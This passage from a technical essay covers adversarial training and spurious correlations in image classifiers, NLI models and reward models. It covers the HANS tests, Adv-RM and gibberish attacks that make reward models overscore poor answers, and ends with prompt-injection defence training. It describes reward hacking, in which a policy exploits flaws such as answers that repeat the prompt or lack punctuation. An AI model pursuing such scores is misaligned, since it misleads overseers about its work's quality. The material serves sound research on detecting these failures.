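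Here θ is the list of weights and σ_θ² is the mean squared error on unaltered data. The adversary contributes ε times a norm of the weights. This is the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 adversary, the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ adversary, and the largest absolute weight for an ℓ1 adversary, which is limited in the total absolute size of its changes.

The effect of the norm is easiest to see with one core feature and one spurious feature that always carry the same information. Standard training has no reason to prefer either. With an adversary, the formula determines how much of the prediction comes from the spurious feature:

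| Size of the spurious feature relative to the core feature | ℓ1 adversary | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Any share is equally good |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 100% |

When the features are the same size, replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71. The sum of the absolute weights stays at 1, so training against an ℓ∞ adversary, which can change every feature by ε at once, does not favor spreading the weight. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of one third on it gives the same prediction as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the same ε changes that prediction only a third as much.

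The table also shows how this argument is consistent with the dog classifier example. The compression artifact belongs in the top row because it is faint and the adversary can easily reverse it. The lawn and the collar belong in the bottom row. The same round of adversarial training can therefore stop the model from relying on the artifact and make it rely more on the lawn.

In the regression model, however, adversarial training cannot lower reliance on the spurious features. The core features contain all the information about the output, so standard training with enough data already ignores the spurious ones completely. The dog classifier starts out relying heavily on a spurious feature, so adversarial training could lower that reliance as well as raise it.

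In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that models adversarially trained with larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets put more weight on the spurious features. With an ℓ∞ budget, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they then disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used all the features were more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones.

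Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They fitted a linear classifier to artificial data, used it to perturb the data, and fitted a second classifier to the result. When the spurious feature was only moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on it in a wide range of cases. When the correlation was very strong, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. Wang and colleagues measure a feature's separability as its squared mean divided by its variance. In the two-feature example, the artifact has a separability of 4 and the dog's shape has a separability of 1, yet an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 removed the artifact. The effect therefore also depends on how large a feature is relative to the budget.

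### Backgrounds in twenty adversarially trained models

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty models adversarially trained on ImageNet, one for each combination of two architectures (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and ten budgets (five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞). They compared these models with standard versions of both networks.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between images whose new background comes from another photograph of the same class and images whose new background comes from a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had larger gaps than the standard models, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds switched from the same class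 to a random class, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

For Waterbirds, the team kept each network's features fixed and trained a new final layer on data in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models then had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the standard models did. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget.

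The ℓ2 results are unlikely to be due to chance, since 19 of 20 comparisons went the same way. The ℓ∞ results, five and six out of ten, are about what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect on backgrounds. For the dog classifier, these results favour an ℓ∞ adversary with the smallest budget that cancels the artifact.

Adversarially trained models are less accurate overall, which might explain why they also do worse on unusual images. To rule this out, the team compared the models on two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. The ratio of accuracy on ImageNet-C to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was roughly the same for all the models. ObjectNet contains workers' photographs of household objects in their own homes, and the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained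 models. The team plausibly attributes the difference to spurious features, but ObjectNet also shows objects from odd angles and in odd rotations, which a network could handle badly without relying on backgrounds.

A further test added noise to either the object or its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. As the ℓ2 budget rose, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the surroundings, both on RIVAL10, a dataset with ten classes, and on an annotated version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. With ℓ∞ training, this happened only on RIVAL10. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the size of the spurious feature explains the difference. Making one class's background look like another's takes a large change when there are ten very different classes, but a small change is enough among 1,000 similar classes, so backgrounds offer less protection there. This explanation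 fits the theory, but they did not measure the sizes.

Their last experiment shows that a spurious feature can improve a model's robustness. They slightly raised one colour channel in every CIFAR-10 image, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five, and varied how often an image had the wrong tint for its class. The more reliable the tint, the more accurate the networks were under attack on test images with the same tints. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as it was without an attack. High accuracy under attack is therefore evidence that a model has learned the core feature only if the test images also break the correlation.

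### Inverse adversarial examples and the background

Some variants of adversarial training may increase background bias in another way. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that use inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to lower the loss instead of raising it. The model is more confident on these images, and training pushes its outputs on ordinary adversarial examples towards its outputs on the inverse ones. If the model recognises sheep partly by grass, the easiest way to make it more confident may be to strengthen its response to the grass, and training then treats that response as the target.

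The team compared the model's attention maps with the foreground and background of each image. As the inverse alterations used in training grew stronger, the maps overlapped more with the background, but they overlapped with the foreground no more than the maps from ordinary adversarial training did.

To correct for the influence of the background, debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT) blanks out the foreground of the inverse example and runs the model on what remains. It subtracts these background scores from the original class scores and uses the difference as the target. A second term in the loss pushes the scores for the whole image away from those for the background. On ImageNet, DHAT reached 65.9% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 62.6% for UIAT, the earlier method with inverse examples. Under a strong attack, accuracy was 41.7% for DHAT and 40.2% for UIAT.

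DHAT improves robustness, but the evidence that it does so by reducing reliance on backgrounds is weaker. The researchers define the foreground as the region that activates the model most, so a lawn that strongly affects the prediction could count as foreground. They also treat the gap between robustness on training and test images as a sign of spurious correlations, and DHAT reduced this gap from 7.9 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. But if dogs stand on lawns in both sets of images, relying on lawns would not create a gap. Test images with swapped backgrounds would have been more informative.

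### When removing one spurious feature strengthens another

The problem also occurs outside adversarial training. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset where the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. It has two spurious features, the background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each feature matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and both mismatch it in only 0.25%.

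The table shows the accuracy of several ResNet-50 networks on images with the training set's mix of backgrounds and objects, and how many points they lost when the background, the object or both were wrong. CutMix, a common augmentation, pastes a piece of one training image into another. Group DRO reweights training toward whichever labelled group of images has the highest loss.

| Training method | Usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
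|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Given only background labels, Group DRO made the background less useful, but the object beside the car still predicted the label in 95% of the images, so the network relied on that object more. Training against an adversary that can alter the artifact but not the lawn likewise makes the network rely more on the lawn.

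The last row shows the remedy Li and colleagues propose. It trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each with images that have a different feature altered. Another layer estimates which final layer suits a given image. The method doesn't need labels for the spurious features, but researchers have to know what the features are and how to alter them.

The team also found a natural example in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to all test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Altering textures during training, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points. This evidence is less convincing than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a six-point increase amounts to three images, and many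 of the other increases were below 10% of the original effect.

*Invisible Shortcuts* reports that training against JPEG traces also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, and presents this as contradicting the Whac-A-Mole result. The two findings are compatible if the traces share a signal, and the paper's analysis of a ResNet-50 supports this. After two of the five blocks of layers, all versions of the network represented the JPEG settings well. In the deeper blocks, this information faded in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but it kept growing in the network trained with strong JPEG correlations, as did information about resizing. A remedy that suppresses fine pixel patterns would then reduce sensitivity to all such traces. It would not reduce reliance on visible cues such as a fire hydrant or a lawn, and the paper measured sensitivity only to processing and camera settings.

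Researchers who remove the compression artifact can therefore expect the classifier to become less sensitive to other processing traces, but they should check whether it relies more on the lawn.

### Checking a retrained model

These results suggest a routine of three kinds of test. Researchers should run it on both the original and the retrained classifier, because a side effect is visible only when the two are compared.

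1. **Break each known correlation separately, then all of them together.** For the dogs, this takes four sets of test photographs with both labels in each: one with the usual artifact and setting, one with only the artifact reversed, one with only the setting reversed, and one with both reversed. Reversing the setting means dogs indoors or on beaches, and lawns without dogs.

2. **Attack the model with an adversary that took no part in its training.** This should include a stronger search within the same budget and an adversary with a different perturbation set, such as one that swaps backgrounds.

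3. **Measure accuracy on ordinary photographs**, both as collected and with the artifact removed from all of them.

The combined set in the first test is necessary because one spurious feature can make up for another. On UrbanCars, the standard network's accuracy dropped 15.3 points when the background was wrong, 11.2 when the object was wrong, and 69.2 when both were wrong. The separate sets are also necessary because the combined figure can improve while the network relies more on one of the features. Group DRO with background labels reduced the combined drop from about 69 to 57 points, but more than doubled the drop from a wrong object.

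In an invented example, the original dog classifier loses 60 points of accuracy when the artifact is reversed, 10 when the setting is reversed and 85 when both are. After retraining, it loses 3, 24 and 30. The classifier is better overall and barely relies on the artifact, but it relies more on the lawn than before. The next step should be to reduce that reliance, not to enlarge the pixel budget. If the two classifiers differ a lot in ordinary accuracy, each loss should also be given as a share of that classifier's ordinary accuracy, as Moayeri and colleagues did.

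For the second test, researchers often use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack. It was 60.5% accurate against ten steps of projected gradient descent, but 53.1% against AutoAttack with the same budget. A model can learn to withstand a particular attack and still have the weakness that the attack exploits. AutoAttack uses the same kind of pixel changes, though, so it can't test whether a model relies on the lawn.

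Ordinary accuracy can fall harmlessly after retraining, because a spurious feature helps on data where the correlation holds. The third test therefore needs the photographs without the artifact. If accuracy falls on the original photographs but not on these, the classifier has probably lost only the artifact. If it falls on both, retraining has probably removed something useful, such as fur texture.

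Researchers also have to keep these test sets out of training and tuning. Otherwise they will choose the model that happens to do best on the correlations they know about, and the tests will overstate how well that model does on other correlations.

### What the other remedies need

A reader of *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* asked whether researchers could train on a different, perhaps much more expensive, dataset instead. They often can, and cheaper options also exist. The remedies differ mainly in what researchers must know about the spurious feature and whether they have examples that break the correlation.

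**Augmentation** changes the training images without searching for the worst case. General augmentation requires no knowledge of the problem, but it is unreliable. On UrbanCars, CutMix tripled the effect of the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested CutMix together with blended images and colour changes on Waterbirds. When every training image followed the correlation, these augmentations lowered accuracy on the worst pairing of bird and background from 33.4% to 15.9%.

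Targeted augmentation alters the suspected feature. Roder and Schweighofer had people mark roughly where the bird was in 287 images, about 5% of the training set, and trained a network to find the birds in the rest. A second network filled in the holes the birds left, and a program pasted birds onto random backgrounds. Even filling the holes with scrambled pixels could work well. This method doesn't need exceptions to the correlation in the data, but somebody has to suspect the background first.

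**Collecting new data** is the most direct remedy if the new photographs come from a source without the correlation. More data from a similar source may not help. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, yet it labelled cartons more accurately when Li and colleagues added the watermark. They found the same watermarks on carton pictures in one of its training collections. Another model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 20 points of accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, while a standard network of the same design lost 50. But when backgrounds became random, the pretrained model lost 10.4 points and the standard network lost 5.4.

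**Group reweighting** divides the training images by label and spurious feature, for example into dogs with the artifact, dogs without it, and the same two groups for other photographs. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, then minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

This resembles the formula for adversarial training, but the maximum is over groups g of real images instead of alterations. It can therefore handle a lawn as easily as an artifact, but it needs a group label for every training image and at least some images in every group. A related method, Just Train Twice, avoids most of the labelling by training one network, then training a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. It still uses group labels on the validation images to choose its settings.

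**Retraining only the last layer** takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the standard way, then replace its final layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common, leaving the other layers unchanged. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for Group DRO and 86.7% for Just Train Twice. On a task of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the spurious feature, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, just below Group DRO's 88.9%.

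The method works because a standard network often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. It classified 38.4% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had evidently learned to recognise birds, though it may have done so during pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many birds.

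They therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the upper half and a harder picture in the lower half, as Shah and colleagues had done. When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer could classify the lower picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the upper digit always matched, this still worked for handwritten digits and clothes in the lower half, but not for cars and trucks. So when the spurious feature predicts the label perfectly and the core feature is hard to learn, a network can learn too little about the core feature for a new last layer to use.

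Roder and Schweighofer's Waterbirds results show how much depends on having exceptions. These are accuracies on the worst group:

| Method | Some birds on the wrong background in training | No such birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Automated background swapping | Over 92% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining fails in the second column because the small dataset for the new layer has no exceptions either. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' result, since they took balanced images from elsewhere. Only the second stage of training needs exceptions. Group DRO also scored lower here than the 91.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues report, possibly because Roder and Schweighofer did not use group labels to decide when to stop training.

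A new last layer can't separate features that the network has already mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on cancers without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on harmless lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons used by the new layer responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. The evidence for this is a few activation maps, which Le and colleagues treat with caution.

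After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on lesions with patches than on those without, by 18 points for harmless lesions and 13 for cancers. A classifier that ignored the patches would do about equally well on both. No cancer photograph originally had a patch, so the researchers had pasted patches into some, including 60 in the balanced set used for retraining. The classifier may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, in which case the balanced set introduced a new spurious feature.

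Retraining only the last layer has a limited effect, even with clean data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with their textures replaced. When shape and texture conflicted, the network then followed shape in 34.0% of its decisions, up from 21.4%. A network trained entirely on such images did so in 81.4%.

| Remedy | What researchers must know | Data required | Main risk |
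|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A perturbation set that reaches the cue | The original training set | More reliance on cues outside the perturbation set |
| General augmentation | Nothing specific | The original training set | Unpredictable effects on each cue |
| Targeted augmentation | The spurious feature and how to alter it | The original set, perhaps a few hundred marked images | Traces of the editing |
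| New data | Which sources lack the correlation | New labelled photographs | Cost, or the same correlation again |
| Group reweighting | The spurious feature in each training image | Some examples in every group | More reliance on unlabelled features |
| Last-layer retraining | The spurious feature in a small set | A small balanced set | The network may not represent the core feature separately |

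Adversarial training is the only targeted remedy that can work on a feature nobody has identified. That advantage matters less once the confirmation test has identified the artifact. If the unprocessed files still exist, saving each one both with and without the processing step is simpler than training an adversary and has less effect on the model's use of fur.

### Lacking a concept and not using it

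Whether a new last layer is enough depends on what the model has already learned. In Barnes's injury example, the model that misses gunshot wounds may lack a concept of injury that covers them, or it may have that concept but apply a narrower one, limited to wounds from swords and knives. An adversary that replaces swords with guns would expose the error in either case, but would not show which explanation is right.

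A reader of the post suggested that the second case is also just a failure to understand injury robustly. Researchers can test this with the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, by keeping the model's representation fixed and training a linear classifier on it to recognise gunshot injuries. The examples should include scenes with guns but no injuries, so that the classifier can't succeed by detecting guns. If the classifier recognises injuries in new scenes, the model already represents the distinction, and a new last layer may be enough. If it fails, the model probably lacks the concept, although the information could be present in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. The model then needs examples of gunshot injuries and training that changes more than its last layer.

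Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes this problem in practice. The AI safety organisation had trained a classifier to block text in which someone gets injured. The post counts not understanding that a scene involves an injury as a failure of capability. The linear test can't detect Barnes's third possibility, a model that understands what people want but pursues another goal. Such a model would also represent gunshot injuries, so a successful test can't distinguish it from a model that has merely learned to rely on swords and knives.

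The dog classifier can be tested the same way, with a few hundred photographs in which the artifact and the lawn are equally common with and without dogs. Fitting the new layer takes minutes, so it is worth trying before adversarial training. If the result recognises spaniels without the artifact and rejects empty lawns, the network had already learned the shape of a dog but gave it too little weight.

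## The same method on text classifiers and reward models

An adversary can slightly change the brightness of every pixel in a photograph of a spaniel, and it will still show the same spaniel. Text has no equally small changes, because an adversary can only add, delete or swap tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. One such change can reverse the meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the plot is not dull" turns praise into a complaint. A person or an automated check therefore has to judge whether an altered text still deserves its original label.

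Projected gradient descent can be applied to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, by altering them within an ℓ2 budget. But the altered numbers usually correspond to no token, so nobody can read the result. Readable adversarial examples have to come from people, rules or another model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several kinds, including typos, token swaps guided by the gradient, replacement words that a language model finds plausible in context, and unrelated sentences inserted into the text. For most of these, an attack succeeds if a text that people judged worse ends up with a higher score than one they judged better. This assumes that the edits never turn the worse text into the better one, which is safe for random typos but less so for hundreds of plausible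 replacements.

### The HANS test

An early example, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), used rules to study natural language inference, the task on which Ravuru and Srivastava later tested BERT. A model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, answered "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. This heuristic is right for 2,158 of the MNLI training examples it applies to and wrong for only 261. In 133 of these exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn to treat such negations as a sign of contradiction and otherwise keep the heuristic.

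The HANS dataset tests this with 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of the pairs, the premise does not entail the hypothesis. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Some of the pairs test two narrower heuristics. One treats a hypothesis as entailed if it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the other does so if it is a complete clause or phrase in the premise.

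Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". On the other pairs, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. Earlier work suggested that it can tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the necessary information but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. Linguists who did not know the test scored 97%. Crowdworkers scored 76%, but they were about equally accurate on both answers, so word overlap is unlikely to explain their errors.

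McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the 392,702 MNLI training examples and retrained the models. Most of them now did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT handled some of the missing types correctly. But when none of the passive premises in the added examples entailed the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passive premises that did. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "no entailment", so retraining had replaced one spurious heuristic with another.

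Researchers have continued to find these heuristics. In tests that Ravuru and Srivastava published in 2026, BERT with standard training scored only 52% on HANS. One method designed to reduce such biases raised this to 65%, but the model was right on only 19% of the pairs where the word-sequence heuristic fails. The method in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) improved fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on HANS, mainly on the pairs without entailment, so these newer models had also been making the errors expected from these heuristics.

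*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examines why language models keep much more of their performance on corrupted text from MNLI than from ANLI, a harder inference dataset. MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. To test this, the researchers hid one word in each example and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. The model succeeded in 43–70% of cases on sentence-pair tasks, but in only 23–35% when the hidden word did not appear elsewhere in the pair. Much of the apparent memorisation was therefore copying from the other sentence, so surface cues that survive the corruption remain a plausible explanation.

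### Searching for a reward model's errors

HANS tests heuristics that people had already thought of. Adv-RM, a method for reward models, searches for errors without such a hypothesis. A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns to give that answer the higher score by minimising

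$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big)\big].$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_ℓ the rejected one and R the score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model relies on a spurious feature, this can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce that feature and its scores rise while its answers get worse.

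Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to find such answers before ordinary training does. The method has four steps:

1. Train an adversarial policy to write answers that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores low. Its reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

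2. Keep only answers that score above T(x) and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. Pair each remaining answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average. Mark the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversarial one as rejected. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
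4. Attack the new model and repeat.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, and C is large enough that missing the threshold is always worse than passing it. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12, so a low score from the second model counted much more than a high score from the target. In a test where another reward model replaced human judgement, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with unequal weights, 16% with equal weights, and never without the threshold.

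Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer higher but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Poor answers that scored highly | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
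| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long answers with nonsense in the middle | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People judged only 50 answers per method, but the differences from other attacks are large. The same people judged that replacing words with synonyms, for example, succeeded 13–20% of the time.

Rewarding answers that repeat the prompt could be a heuristic learned from the data, like word overlap in HANS, because good answers usually share many words with the question. It is harder to see why the answers people prefer would lack punctuation. The researchers did not trace any of these errors to the preference data, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all to other reward models. However, those models had different training data, so this result does not replace the transfer check described earlier.

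The retraining experiments used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and further rounds helped little. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a conventional one. The paper's introduction describes the gain as three times as many steps without reward hacking. The best quality reached in the simulated experiments improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that training stayed stable for longer. The procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224.

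Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the pairs are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. Something similar happened with the passive sentences in HANS.

A failed attack after two rounds shows only that this kind of search no longer finds errors, and Tamber and colleagues point out that Adv-RM was not tested against standard attacks. They trained reward models on several kinds of altered text and attacked each model with all of them. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

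| Training | Typos and word swaps | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible replacement words | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word swaps | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Altered embeddings | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
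| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

In the last column, an attack succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence raises a good answer's score at all. In the other columns, the adversary could edit a poor answer for up to 512 steps, so high success rates are unsurprising. Training still made the attacks harder. With the combined method, for example, the adversary needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49 when making plausible replacements. Some of these attacks may also have improved the poor answer, in which case the higher score would not be an error.

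The combined method also helped in RLHF. A language model judge preferred policies trained with the combined reward model in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the standard reward model in 40–43%, with the rest tied. The improvement is small but consistent, and the method doesn't need an adversarial policy or a second reward model.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM has no person check its training pairs. It treats disagreement between two reward models as a sign that an answer is bad, which fails when both models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem by splitting each score into parts. In simplified form, the score from reward model j is

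$$R_j=q+c+u_j,$$

where q is the true quality of the answer, c is the error that all the models share and uⱼ is model j's own error. Subtracting one score from another leaves u₁ − u₂, and the shared error disappears. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover it. If q were higher by some amount and c lower by the same amount, every score would be unchanged.

Putting these scores into Adv-RM's objective with λ = 10 gives

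$$R_1-10R_2=-9(q+c)+u_1-10u_2.$$

The adversary therefore looks for answers with a low q + c. A bad answer that both models overrate has a low q but a high c, so the adversary gains no more from it than from a good answer. The search fails to recognise shared heuristics and also steers away from them. Nakkiran's attack likewise found only defects of a single image classifier, because it avoided patterns that other networks had also learned.

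Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Adv-RM, can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly. This is a serious limitation for finding dataset correlations, since two models trained on the same preferences are likely to learn the same correlations. In Adv-RM's simulated experiments, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data.

The limitation is only partial, because two models can learn the same heuristic but apply it to different degrees on unusual answers. For example, reward models often favour long answers, but in the simulated experiments, policies trained with Adv-RM's reward models showed little tendency to write longer ones. Disagreement between models also correlated strongly with lower quality on the adversary's answers (−0.70), though barely on ordinary answers (−0.05). However, the quality scores came from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward,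 which had itself rewarded nonsense in the middle of long answers.

The results for that model suggest how a judge can miss errors it shares with the target. People judged 83% of the attacks on the model successful, but Llama 405B, a judge from the same model family, counted only 24% as successful. Its judgments matched people's much more closely on the two reward models from other families. This is only one case, and inconsistent verdicts could also have lowered the 24% figure, because a preference counted only if it held when the order of the answers was swapped. It would still be unwise to choose a second reward model or a judge from the target's own family.

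Adding more models helps only partly. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, averaging four reward models reduced error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on math problems and rewarded it with the average judgement of four different language models. The share of correct answers rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

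Finding shared errors therefore requires information from outside the models. A program can check answers to mathematics problems. For open questions, people could label a sample of the adversary's answers in each round, including some that both reward models rate highly. Researchers can also start from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in reward models to their training data and reduces them with pairs of answers, each written to counter a specific bias. This can work on a heuristic that every model has learned, but only after someone has identified it.

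### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM's adversary writes more or less ordinary language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by using a fixed substitution to replace the tokens in an attacking model's output with others, which turned it into gibberish. The attacking model learned which outputs became high-scoring gibberish using only the reward model's scores. They tried two kinds of substitution on two reward models and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

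| Text scored | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, first substitution | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second substitution | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Between 93% and 100% of the optimised texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The texts consist of code fragments and words from several languages, often repeated. Anyone can see that they are not real answers, so this method, unlike Adv-RM, does not need a second reward model to identify bad texts.

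It is much less clear that these texts reveal a correlation in the preference data. People comparing answers would rarely, if ever, have seen anything like them, so the data contain almost no information about how to score them. The high scores could come from how the reward model happens to extrapolate its learned rule to inputs far from its training data. In that case, the scores would be closer to a defect than to a spurious heuristic.

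Reward models' preference for long answers is an obvious candidate for a learned correlation, but it can't explain the result by itself, because the random texts were also 2,048 tokens long and scored badly. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the optimised texts from one experiment, the average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about 7, and then jumped to more than 30 at the full 2,048. A simple preference for length, or for some frequently repeated word, would have raised the score more steadily. The jump may partly reflect the attack itself, since the attacking model was rewarded only for complete texts and not for beginnings that scored well on their own.

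The gibberish fragments could still contain patterns that predict human preferences in ordinary answers, just as the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues contained patterns that predict image classes. Researchers could test this by adapting the transfer and relabelling checks. They would first score the fragments with new reward models trained on the same preferences. They would then train a reward model on pairs in which the fragments are labelled as preferred, and test it on ordinary pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not run these tests.

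They suggest adversarial training on the gibberish as future work. The gibberish would be easy to label correctly, but a reward model could learn to reject it without changing how it scores readable answers. Such training might prevent one kind of reward hacking but leave the model's spurious heuristics intact.

### Shortcuts learned from defence training

Adversarial training can also introduce new heuristics when the adversarial examples resemble one another. For example, developers train language models to resist prompt injection, in which text that a model reads, such as a web page, contains malicious instructions. The training data contain harmless and malicious examples, and the malicious ones often share surface features. The malicious instructions may come late in the input, use certain words or concern a few topics. A model can do well on such data by reacting to these features.

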